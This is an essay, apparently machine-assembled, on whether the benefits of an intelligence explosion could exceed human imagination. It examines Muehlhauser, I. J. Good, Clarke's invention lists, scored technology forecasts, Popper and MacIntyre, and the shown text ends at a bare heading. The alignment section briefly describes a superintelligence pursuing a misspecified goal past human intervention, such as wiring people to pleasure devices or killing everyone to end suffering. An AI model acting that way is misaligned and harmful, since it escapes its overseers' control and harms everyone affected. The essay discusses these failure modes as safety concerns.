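# Could the benefits of an intelligence explosion exceed what we can imagine? The argument and its limits

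## The claim and the terms it depends on

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that machine intelligence quickly rises far above the human level. Most writing about it concerns whether it could happen and whether people would survive it. A smaller debate concerns how good the result could be if everything went well. Some writers hold that the benefits could exceed anything a person alive now can imagine. Their main reason is that people in the past could not imagine the benefits that later generations enjoyed, and there is no obvious reason to think that people today are any better at it.

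Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, gave the argument a short, quotable form in *Engineering Utopia*, the last of the fifteen chapters of his book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. The chapter dates from 2012, and he was still revising it that November, since a footnote cites a source he consulted on the 10th. The book is dated 2013 (Muehlhauser 2013), and MIRI announced the ebook on 13 April of that year (MIRI 2013).

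### Muehlhauser's sketch of utopia

The benefits of a successful intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser writes, "could be much greater than we can currently imagine, for our imaginations are limited." He first gives examples from the past. Cave dwellers watched birds but could not have imagined that millions of people would fly around the world in jets, and they looked at the night sky but never dreamt that anyone would walk on the moon. He adds that the average person once could not expect to live much past thirty. That last example is shaky because, as a reader pointed out on the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* discussion page, life expectancy can be thirty at birth but sixty for those who reach fifteen when many people die in early childhood.

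He then describes what the future could bring, starting with the end of pain. He argues that pain results from human biology and our ignorance of how to change it, that no law of physics requires it, and that a body could carry the same warnings without the hurt. He makes the same argument about ageing and death. One species of jellyfish does not die of old age, and a mind running on a computer could have backup copies. He then turns to molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects atom by atom, which he traces to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. He expects that it could make food and housing about as plentiful as air. It would also allow computers powerful enough to simulate whole worlds, and people could spend a lifetime inside one. To suggest what such a life might feel like, he uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", which is written in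 the voice of someone from the far future.

He thinks all this could come fast. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who counts nine doublings of the world economy in the hunter-gatherer era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. If each era has roughly the same number of doublings, the next era is already due. Later writers argue that change could be fast because AI would do research, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says this could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

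Muehlhauser offers his examples as a "bare minimum", in the spirit of exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physical law permits without claiming that anyone can build it now. He cautions that the actual outcome "will likely be completely different, for example much less anthropomorphic". A reader on the discussion page asked why a good outcome, presumably one designed around human preferences, would not be more human in character. Muehlhauser's two statements are consistent if the examples show only the minimum of how good the future could be and don't predict what it would contain. The claim is still odd, because he doesn't expect anything he describes in detail to happen in that form.

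Other readers doubted that the floor was as attractive as he thought. One wrote that many people, asked to imagine a life without pain, would think of losing sad music and other experiences that matter to them. This reader preferred the philosopher David Pearce's narrower aim of ending *involuntary* suffering, and wanted death to remain a choice.

He ends the chapter with an appeal, writing that people will get this future only if they put "utopia tomorrow" ahead of small gains in lives that are already comfortable. The preceding chapter, discussed below, gives reason not to read this as a call to build the machines as soon as possible, though the line could be read that way on its own.

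### Good's machine and the word "successful"

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He had described the process in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

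"Superintelligence" now usually means an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, which is close to what Good had in mind. He thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once the first such machine existed. Whether it would depends on the returns on reinvested intelligence, or how much each round of improvement adds to the next. Yudkowsky calls this an open problem.

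Good also described the effects as unimaginable well before Muehlhauser did. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, he judges it more probable than not that someone will build the machine within the twentieth century, and adds that it will transform society "in an unimaginable way". He was wrong about the date, and he does not say in that sentence whether the transformation would be good or bad.

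I. J. Good also attached a condition to his conclusion about the last invention, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, a case for ethics students by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes the condition when it quotes the passage, while MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation just before it.

In Muehlhauser's sentence, the word "successful" replaces Good's condition. An intelligence explosion is successful if the resulting systems serve good ends, so that humanity survives and benefits. This requires solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people actually want it to pursue. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says this is hard partly because people struggle to specify objectives completely and correctly. A badly stated goal is a nuisance in a weak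 system, because someone notices and fixes it, but a superintelligence might pursue the same goal past the point where anyone could step in.

This is the main theme of Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, and Connolly and colleagues repeat two of its examples. A very powerful machine told to maximise pleasure might wire everyone up to a device that administers endless pleasant experiences. If told to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone, since the dead do not suffer. Both instructions come from moral theories that serious people have defended.

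Stating the right goal would not be enough either. In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, the chapter before the one on utopia, Muehlhauser lists problems that researchers had yet to solve. A system that rewrites its own way of making decisions needs some assurance that the rewrite will serve its goals, and the decision theories of the time ran into logical problems there. If a system comes to understand the world in new terms, a goal stated in the old terms may no longer refer to anything definite. He adds that researchers have to solve these problems in time, and he thought safety research was losing its race with capability research.

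Muehlhauser also makes an assumption about sharing. He expects today's luxuries to be more or less equally available to everyone because manufacture would cost so little. But cheap manufacture does not by itself determine who owns the machines or who may use them, so a "successful" explosion in his sense also requires an answer to both questions.

The claim describes how large the benefits could be if the explosion succeeds, without giving a probability that it will. Muehlhauser thought that an intelligence explosion would by default serve accidentally disastrous ends, because nobody knew how to give an AI benevolent goals. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, state that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, but that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

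This literature calls the bad outcomes existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth. The second part matters because people could survive and still lose nearly all of that value. Muehlhauser mentions one such case, a stable worldwide totalitarian state that halts science, though he thinks it unlikely.

To weigh the two halves against each other, most writers use expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of £500 has an expected value of £50. If the other nine chances in ten each cost the holder £60, the expected value falls to £50 minus £54, a loss of £4. Without those losses, a ticket with a one-in-100,000 chance of £5 million would also have an expected value of £50. Whether the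 benefits have a limit therefore matters a great deal, because if they can be arbitrarily large, a tiny chance of them can outweigh any fixed loss, at least in this calculation.

### Three meanings of "more than we can imagine"

People use the phrase for at least three different situations, and Muehlhauser does not say which he means.

In the first case, nobody has predicted the event, although anyone could have understood the prediction. For example, a woman goes out for milk and meets her future husband in the queue. She had no idea that morning that this would happen, but she would have understood if someone had told her.

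In the second, nobody could form the concept. For example, a two-year-old whose parents pay into a pension for her cannot look forward to it, however carefully they explain it. Understanding a pension requires concepts she doesn't have yet, such as wages, interest and old age. She will acquire them in time. The word "currently" in Muehlhauser's sentence leaves open whether adult humans would likewise acquire the concepts that a superintelligence uses or would never be able to.

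In the third, people can describe something well but still fail to grasp how large it is or how much it is worth. Muehlhauser gives an example in an earlier chapter, which a reader quotes on the discussion page. People will not pay much more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. They understand both numbers, but they picture a single drowning bird and give according to how that picture makes them feel.

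Muehlhauser's examples fall under different meanings. The cave dwellers could see birds fly, so they had some idea of flight, but they had no inkling that people would do it and lacked most of the ideas that go into a jet engine. Lives without pain, ageing or poverty are easy to describe, so if they exceed the imagination, they do so in the third way. His caveat that the real outcome will be completely different is closer to the second. These meanings call for different kinds of support. A long list of failed predictions supports a claim about prediction. Showing that there are goods no human can conceive of requires a different sort of argument, and showing that people undervalue goods they can already describe requires evidence about how people value things.

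### The argument in numbered steps

Muehlhauser wrote for a general audience and did not set his reasoning out formally. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. Earlier people failed to imagine many of the benefits that later people enjoyed.
2. People now are limited in the same way.
3. What holds humanity back now is mainly a shortage of intelligence, and only to a lesser degree the laws of physics.
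4. The things that nobody now foresees would be good.

Therefore the benefits of a successful intelligence explosion could be greater than anyone can now imagine.

The first two premises together make an argument from experience that human imagination has fallen short before and will probably do so again. They don't involve machines, and on their own they would support the same conclusion about the next thousand years of ordinary history. The third premise brings in AI. Muehlhauser writes that present limits come from human intelligence and from the resources that people at their present level of intelligence can use. If he is right, a large increase in intelligence would remove the main obstacle, and much of what might have taken thousands of years could arrive within a few decades or less.

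Muehlhauser leaves the fourth premise unstated. Without it, the argument shows only that the future could be *stranger* than anyone can imagine, and a strange future may be terrible. He recognizes this, and opens the chapter by granting that nothing in physics rules out humanity's miserable failure. If a "successful" explosion is good by definition, the fourth premise holds, but the question is then how likely success is, and the first three premises have no bearing on that.

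No recommendation follows from the four premises alone. Some people add that because the benefits could be so large, humanity should accept a serious risk to get them, or should hurry. These are separate recommendations. Someone could favour waiting fifty years and then going ahead despite whatever risk remained, and someone else could favour speed because they think the risk is already small. Justifying either recommendation requires information that the premises don't include, such as the probability of success, the value of what humanity would be risking, and the benefits and harms of delay.

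Muehlhauser does not take the step. In the chapter before "Engineering Utopia" he asks for "differential intellectual progress", his term for advancing work on making AI safe ahead of work on making it powerful. He writes that the first superhuman AI has to be safe because there may be no second chance. He advises giving money to organisations doing safety research and persuading influential people to take the problem seriously. In this context, "utopia tomorrow" is a request for patience and funding. Good did want to build the machine early, but his reason was survival, not the size of the benefits. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

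## Inventions that earlier generations did and did not foresee

Muehlhauser's first premise is that earlier people failed to imagine many of the benefits that later people enjoyed. The best-known attempt to classify such failures is *Profiles of the Future* (1962) by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. He had been promoting space travel since the 1930s, and for much of that time eminent scientists were telling the public that it was impossible. His first two chapters discuss how such experts go wrong.

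### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Clarke calls it a failure of nerve when someone has all the facts that make a development possible and still declares it impossible. His main example is the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, who thought he had shown that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air.

Newcomb had serious reasons for doubting that people would fly. In his 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?*, he pointed out that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. Because this favors small machines, he expected a watchmaker to build the first successful one, and expected it to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought anything larger would need a new metal or a new force. He later added that an aeroplane stays up only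 while it moves, so he could not see how a pilot would ever land one. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates that objection to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

The scaling rule is sound, but it shows only that large machines are harder to fly than small ones. Newcomb had no good way to work out how large a machine could be and still fly. In extracts collected in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025), Clarke says that the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print and that Newcomb did not understand them.

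In 1926 a professor named A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine supplies fewer than 1,500, and he concluded that a shot at the Moon was basically impossible. Clarke replies, in a chapter reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), that only the payload has to escape, not the fuel. Since the explosive supplies about a tenth of the energy needed, each pound sent up requires at least ten pounds of it, and in practice much more. The website's editor notes that Bickerton was discussing a gun, which makes his reasoning look a little better, since the gas in a gun barrel has to keep up with the shell.

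A failure of imagination happens when the vital facts are still undiscovered and nobody considers that they might exist. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could learn the distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but never their chemical composition. The spectroscope proved him wrong. It spreads light into a spectrum of colours, where each chemical element leaves a distinct pattern of lines, so astronomers can tell what a star contains. Clarke doesn't blame Comte, because he thinks nobody could have imagined the spectroscope.

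The two failures are less distinct than Clarke makes them. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in sunlight some twenty years before Comte wrote, so Comte could have read about them. But nobody knew what they meant until Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen matched such lines to elements around 1860.

The distinction still matters for Muehlhauser's premise. Newcomb had to imagine a flying machine to declare it impossible, so his mistake is evidence of disbelief. Only failures of imagination support the claim that some benefits lie beyond what people can picture. Clarke says that breakthroughs of this kind "can never be anticipated", and the philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre offered their own arguments for that claim.

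### Clarke's two lists

Clarke went on to list inventions and discoveries under two headings. Arsov copies the lists from the 1999 edition. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Unexpected | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and engines | – | Steam engines, cars, submarines, aircraft, spacecraft, levitation, teleportation |
| Communication and recording | Photography, recorded sound, radio and television | Telephones, telepathy, talking to the dead |
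| Energy and matter | Nuclear energy, X-rays, lasers and masers, superconductors and superfluids | Death rays, turning one element into another |
| Electronics and measurement | Transistors and electronics generally, atomic clocks, the Mössbauer effect | – |
| Physical theory | Relativity, quantum mechanics | – |
| The Earth and the sky | What the stars are made of, planets too faint to see, the ionosphere, the Van Allen belts | – |
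| The past and the future | Carbon dating and similar methods | Watching past or future events directly |
| Life and the body | – | Immortality, artificial life, invisibility |

Everything in the unexpected column already existed or was established science when Clarke wrote, and as far as he knew, nobody had foreseen any of it much in advance. The expected column contains ideas that were already hundreds or thousands of years old. People had achieved some of them, and others may be impossible.

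Clarke asked what Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin would make of modern machines. He thought all four would understand a diesel engine or a helicopter once they got over their surprise at the quality of the workmanship. But he thought they would not understand a nuclear reactor or a radar set, however clever they were, because they had no concept of atomic fission or electron beams.

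Clarke's best example, in the chapter included in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*, is the atomic bomb. Suppose someone told a physicist in 1890 that two pieces of a certain metal are harmless apart but, brought together suddenly, release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The physicist could have explained exactly why this was nonsense. Energy needs a source, such as a chemical reaction, a battery or a spring, and this output was more than a million times what the most powerful chemical reaction could give. Knowing more of the physics of his day would only have made him more certain.

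In The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly revisits Clarke's lists. He calls Clarke's method the "perplex the ancient" test and notes that, as far as he knows, Clarke did not search old books for the first mention of each idea. Kelly made his own lists for the following 45 years and concluded that people expect an invention when it has a good analogy to something familiar that they can picture. Genetically modified crops can be understood as another form of breeding, and the World Wide Web as the universal library people had long wanted. DNA fingerprinting, however, would take a great deal of explaining, and virtual reality has no good analogy. Kelly predicts that the biggest future surprises will involve invisible forces, and he thinks almost nothing a pill could do would surprise anyone.

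The pattern is plausible, but it comes from a list that Kelly made himself and admits is subjective. Whether an invention would have baffled earlier people is also a separate question from whether they foresaw it. Leonardo would probably have understood photography quickly, because he described the camera obscura, a dark box in which light from a small hole throws a picture on the wall, yet Clarke counts photography as unexpected. Clarke counts teleportation as expected because the idea is old, though it would baffle Leonardo and everyone alive today. Newcomb sorted inventions differently in 1901. He guessed that the wisest person of a century earlier, trying to imagine the wildest possible future, would have included the flying machine but not the railway or the telephone, whereas Clarke counts the telephone as expected.

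### Muehlhauser's examples under the test

The three examples in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* are jet travel, walking on the Moon and living past thirty. All three belong with the expected inventions. Ovid tells how Daedalus made wings for himself and his son Icarus. In the second century Lucian of Samosata wrote a story in which a whirlwind carries a ship to the Moon, whose people are at war with the people of the Sun. In the thirteenth century Roger Bacon described a flying machine whose pilot would beat the air with artificial wings. Octave Chanute, an engineer who encouraged the Wright brothers, wrote in an article available on todayinsci that flight had obsessed people for perhaps four or five thousand years. As for long life, Methuselah lives 969 years in Genesis.

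These stories come from societies with writing. Muehlhauser was talking about cave dwellers, whose stories nobody can check, though they could have got the idea of flight from birds. Ancient writers do not seem to have imagined how ordinary flight would become, with strangers sitting in rows seven miles up.

X-rays are a stronger case. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them by accident in 1895, and Clarke says that nobody had predicted rays that pass through solid matter. Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the time, thought the news was a hoax.

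Nuclear energy is also a strong example of an invention that earlier generations could not have predicted, but only for those who lived before the discovery of radioactivity. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and by the 1930s the physicist Ernest Rutherford was mocking people who expected to harness the energy in matter. Rutherford overlooked the possibility of a reaction that would release more energy than it took to start. The fission of uranium turned out to be one, and it could spread through the fuel much as a fire does.

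Even with X-rays, people wanted the benefit long before anyone had the means. In Apollonius of Rhodes's story of the Argonauts, one of them can see beneath the ground. A doctor in Apollonius's day would surely have liked to see a broken bone without cutting the patient open, but nobody could imagine how to do it. This narrows the support for Muehlhauser's premise, which is about *benefits*, because history offers many examples of unimaginable methods but fewer of unimaginable benefits. Quantum mechanics may be one such benefit, because it answers questions that nobody before 1900 knew how to ask.

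Muehlhauser describes the end of ageing and minds running on computers, which are close to two items in Clarke's expected column, immortality and artificial life. His simulated worlds seem more novel, at least if Kelly is right about virtual reality. Most of Muehlhauser's sketch therefore consists of old wishes. He says that the real outcome will probably be completely different, but anything truly unforeseen would have to be an addition to the sketch.

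### Consequences are harder to foresee than devices

According to Kelly on The Technium, Clarke thought that devices were easier to foresee than their effects. He held that anyone could imagine a car, since it was a carriage without a horse, but that it was hard to imagine the huge car parks and drive-through restaurants that would follow once everybody had one.

In a talk at the California Institute of Technology, Clarke gave the same example from the sceptics' side. When the first cars appeared, people pointed out that even a reliable one would have limited use because there were no proper roads outside cities. They did not foresee that cars would lead people to build those roads. Clarke also told of a chief engineer of the British post office who said that Americans might need the telephone but that Britain had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer understood what a telephone did but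 took it for a substitute for messengers.

These are anecdotes, and Clarke chose them because they make his point. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, tested the idea systematically by comparing predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts did little better than anyone else, and expertise in the particular field did not help. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on its author's impressions from reading many old forecasts, also describes futurists as good at judging what would become feasible but poor at foreseeing the long-term social consequences.

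This is better evidence for Muehlhauser's premise than his own examples are, because most of a technology's value to people comes from its consequences. The first cars were unreliable toys for the rich, and the car became valuable because of the way of living that grew up around it. Its harm also came from that way of living, and Clarke compared the casualties on the roads with those of a small war.

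### How large the unforeseen benefits were

The economist William Nordhaus measured one such benefit in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), a study of artificial light. People buy candles, lamp oil and bulbs to get light, so Nordhaus calculated how long an average worker had to work to pay for 1,000 lumen-hours, about what a 75-watt incandescent bulb gives in an hour. For the earliest periods, he burned wood and lit an ancient oil lamp himself, and measured the light with a meter.

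In 1800, it took about 5.4 hours of work to earn a given amount of light from tallow candles. In 1992, it took 0.00012 hours, less than half a second, to earn the same amount from a compact fluorescent bulb. Measured in labour, light had become about 45,000 times cheaper. Conventional price indices track the price of the candle or bulb and largely ignore how much light it gives. Nordhaus estimates that they overstate the rise in the price of light over the period roughly a thousandfold.

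This does not make light 45,000 times as valuable, because the first candle in a dark house does more good than the hundredth. A person in 1800 could also picture a brilliantly lit room, since palaces had them, but nobody could have guessed that a labourer would one day have such a room and take it for granted. Of the three meanings of "more than we can imagine" set out earlier, this fits the one in which people can describe a good but not grasp how large it is.

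A similar case from medicine shows that a benefit can be enormous without being hard to imagine. The historian David Landes begins *The Wealth and Poverty of Nations* (1998) with the death of Nathan Rothschild, who was probably the richest man in the world. In 1836 Rothschild developed an abscess, the infection spread, and he died at 58 although he could afford any doctor in Europe. Antibiotics that now cost a few pounds would very likely have saved him. They would have been worth a large part of his fortune to him, but records of medical spending don't show a benefit of that size. Rothschild would not have found the idea of such a medicine strange, because he already knew he wanted a cure. By Kelly's standard, a medicine that cures an infection is about the least surprising invention there could be.

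### Clarke's own forecasts

Clarke gave a talk at Caltech in about 1970 (he says that the Early Bird satellite, launched in 1965, is five years old). Most of his forecasts were for 2001 or earlier, so we can now check how well a practised forecaster did.

| Forecast | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A home console with screen, camera, keyboard and microphone, for exchanging pictures and text with anyone | Within ten years | Right, but some twenty years too early |
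| News from any paper in the world on a screen at home | With the console | Right, though printed newspapers have survived |
| Telephone calls at a flat rate, whatever the distance | No date | Largely right |
| Satellites that broadcast directly to ordinary homes | Soon | Right |
| Larger cities, which then die out | 2001, then a century later | Right about growth; no sign yet of the dying out |
| Dehydrated meals that a machine stores and cooks on request | A couple of decades | Wrong; microwave meals come closest |
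| Animal servants, perhaps bred from chimpanzees | By 2001 | Wrong |
| Ultra-intelligent machines | Probably by 2001 | Wrong |

Clarke predicted communications very well and nearly everything else badly. His wrong predictions were bold ones. The Technium's *The Futurist's Dilemma* describes a 1964 BBC programme in which he said that a prediction that sounds reasonable is probably wrong, because the future will be fantastic. His prediction that people would breed apes to do housework was fantastic, but it didn't come true.

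Clarke successfully predicted the electronic library, but he did not foresee word search, the feature that makes it so useful. In the foreword to the 1999 edition of his book, which Arsov also quotes, he says that in 1962 he would have believed in a book-sized object holding a whole library, but not that anyone could find any word in it instantly. By 1970 he was forecasting a worldwide electronic library, but he imagined people retrieving a book by dialling a number of 20 or 30 digits, and still had not thought of searching for a word.

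### What systematic scoring found

One person's forecasts are weak evidence, so several people have scored larger collections for accuracy. The most studied dates from 1967, when Herman Kahn, a military strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the twentieth century.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The scale ran from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true) through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016) describes this method in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

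About 45% of the forecasts on the list passed. Cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business were among the best, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, assessed the same list and found that 49% of the forecasts had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

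Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. That remark is open to interpretation, but Muehlhauser checked it against a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener gave these even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the first list was more likely than that, they must have given each item a probability above 83%. On this reading they were hugely overconfident. Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts the same questions in 1967, so it is hard to tell whether 45% was a poor score for the time.

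Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, while every other field was below roughly 50%. He attributes this to trends already visible in 1967, when the equipment was becoming steadily cheaper and more capable. The economist John Kay reached a similar view of the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argues that anyone who had projected the pace of the mid-1960s forward would have expected far more change than happened in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, and too little only in electronics.

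This is some evidence against Muehlhauser's first premise. If people's imaginations always fell short, forecasts would err mostly by being too modest, but in most fields Kahn and Wiener imagined more than was achieved in the next third of a century. However, the scoring penalises forecasts for being early, while Muehlhauser's claim has no deadline. Some of the misses may yet come true, as hibernation could in 2150.

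A later project tried to choose its forecasters more fairly. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Muehlhauser had written his evaluation, asked the research firm Arb to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Clarke. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, on his blog Cold Takes, he explains that he chose these three because they had thought hard about the future and had not become famous for predicting it correctly. Over about eight weeks, Arb gathered as much of their non-fiction as it could find in digital form, picked out the predictions and paid contractors to help score several hundred of them. None of the three was right much more than half the time, and Heinlein did clearly worse than the others. Karnofsky thought that such people had done well enough for long-range forecasting to be worth attempting.

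The programmer Dan Luu disagrees. In *Futurist predictions*, he took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them himself. According to a summary in *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he concludes that their record is quite bad and that this counts against current attempts to forecast the far future. Part of the disagreement is over how to score the predictions. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply that defends Karnofsky, says its author would judge such records rather differently. Many of the old predictions are vague enough that either side has a reasonable case.

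All of these studies measure how many predictions came true, whereas Muehlhauser's premise concerns how much of what came about had been predicted. A forecaster could score 100% by making ten safe predictions and still miss everything important in the next century. To test the premise directly, someone would have to list the most valuable developments of a period without looking at any forecasts, then search the earlier literature for each of them. None of the scorings described here used this method, and Kelly noticed that Clarke hadn't either.

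### Remembering only the surprises that came true

Most collections of failed predictions consist of memorable failures. Suppose that the experts of 1900 dismissed a thousand proposed inventions and were right about 980 of them. The twenty mistakes would make an entertaining chapter, and a reader who knew only that chapter would conclude that experts who say "impossible" are nearly always wrong, which is roughly what Clarke says about distinguished elderly scientists.

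Experts who were right are much harder to remember, and books about the hazards of prediction leave them out. Newcomb gives an example in the same article in which he dismisses flight. The US Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to try to make rain by setting off dynamite. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd, but the scientists were right.

Overly optimistic forecasts are also forgotten. In the 1920s the publisher Kegan Paul commissioned a series of short books in which leading thinkers described the future. Most of the books are now forgotten, according to Times Higher Education's *Galactic gadgetry* (1995), which cites forecasts of flying boats with twenty engines crossing the oceans at 100 miles an hour. Other predictions in the series were too pessimistic, such as that films would stay silent and that atomic energy would prove impossible.

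The way Arthur C. Clarke drew up his lists of expected and unexpected inventions makes it look as though unforeseen inventions always arrive and foreseen ones only sometimes do. Everything on the unexpected list is real, because nobody can list an unforeseen invention that never arrived. The expected list also includes things nobody has achieved, such as telepathy and talking to the dead.

This selection doesn't undermine Muehlhauser's first premise, which is only that earlier people missed many benefits, because a fair number of good examples is enough to establish it. Selection is a bigger problem when someone uses the examples to judge how likely or how large the next surprise will be, since that requires knowing about the surprises that failed to come. Newcomb made a related point in 1901, when he said that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a bad argument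 if people have long sought a particular wonder and never found it. He was wrong about the aeroplane, but in the same article he predicted that the new century's progress would come along lines that no one could anticipate.

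## Why new knowledge cannot be described before it exists

Muehlhauser's second premise is that people now are limited in the same way as earlier people. One could defend it by assuming that the past pattern will continue. Without relying on the historical record, the philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argue that nobody can predict certain discoveries, because anyone who could describe such a discovery in advance would already have made it. If they are right, this limit applies to a physicist today as much as to a cave dweller.

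### Popper's five steps

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the view that the social sciences should predict history by finding the laws or rhythms beneath it. Marx was one of his main examples. Popper admitted that his book *The Poverty of Historicism* had only shown this to be a poor method, without refuting it. He outlined a refutation in a preface dated July 1957, which also appears in the Spanish edition, Popper's *La miseria del historicismo* (1972):

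1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no science of history that makes predictions as physics does.
5. Therefore historicism has an impossible aim.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, then "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes this line and uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had known clearly what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957.

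Popper conceded that this was not a proof, but he published a longer one elsewhere that covers machines as well as people. Suppose a computer will work on a problem from noon until one o'clock, and someone asks it for the answer at noon. It can give the answer only if it has already found it, and then it is no longer predicting a future result. Popper claims that no scientific predictor, however complex, can predict its own future results, and that a society of predictors can't either.

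He acknowledged that economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions, and that the argument rules out historical predictions only to the extent that the events depend on new knowledge. Demographers can estimate how many people will turn 30 in 2050, for example, because those people have already been born. Step 3 is therefore too broad as he words it.

The proof also applies only to predicting one's own discoveries. A physicist from today who secretly watched a civilisation with the scientific knowledge of 1890 could predict that it would discover nuclear fission. A superintelligence might likewise know what human scientists were about to discover, though by Popper's reasoning it could not know its own future discoveries.

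Critics have attacked the second step too. One, in Mises Wire, points out that people foresaw television in outline, and that future people will keep much of what is known now. In 1878 the magazine *Punch* printed a cartoon of a couple in London talking to their daughter in Ceylon while watching her on a screen above the fireplace, though Clarke counted television as unexpected. The cartoonist did not know how to build such a device. Popper's argument does not rule out this kind of outline, which can be enough for people to understand what the benefit would be.

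The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, reviewing the book in *Historical Laws* (1959), thought Popper had announced the collapse of historicism too early. He objected that historical conditions shape the growth of knowledge. This is true, and someone who knew those conditions might predict that a rich country with good universities will make many discoveries, but they could not predict from this what the discoveries will be.

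### MacIntyre's wheel

MacIntyre gives a simpler version in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credits to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realizes with dismay that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because he has just invented it by describing it.

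MacIntyre's argument covers only rational predictions of radically new concepts, meaning predictions that have grounds, unlike lucky guesses or prophecies. One objection is that people predicted flying machines thousands of years before anyone built one. MacIntyre replies that a flying machine was never a *radically* new concept, because anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can put the two together. The argument also applies outside science. He thinks nobody could have predicted Greek tragedy before the Athenians invented it.

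This fits the failures of imagination in the previous section better than the failures of nerve, and it explains why the jet was a weak example for Muehlhauser to use. But MacIntyre gives no test for when a concept is radically new, and even the wheel might be an additive construction for someone who has watched a log roll downhill.

The example also works so well because describing a wheel is most of what it takes to invent one. By contrast, Wells's novel described atomic bombs thirty-one years before anyone built one, and building them took an enormous industrial effort.

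MacIntyre adds a second argument, from mathematics. He says no computer program could pick out some of the unproved statements in a branch of mathematics that mathematicians will prove within ten years. His reason is that the logician Alonzo Church showed that no mechanical procedure can decide whether any given statement of a rich enough mathematical system is provable. This goes too far, because Church's result only rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement. It does not rule out a program that picks some promising statements and is usually right about them, which is what MacIntyre's program would have to do. MacIntyre himself calls this an area of some logical controversy, and he doesn't claim to have proved that radical innovation will stay unpredictable. He says only that he can make no sense of the idea that it could become predictable.

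The wheel example still supports Muehlhauser's second premise in a way that a list of failed forecasts can't, because it holds for any generation. But it has two gaps. First, it applies only if radically new concepts are still to come, and it gives no reason to think they are. Second, neither Popper nor MacIntyre gives any reason to believe in goods that humans could never understand. The Stone Age listener presumably understood the wheel after a few minutes of explanation, and people who lack a concept now may also learn it quickly later.

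### Vinge's wall

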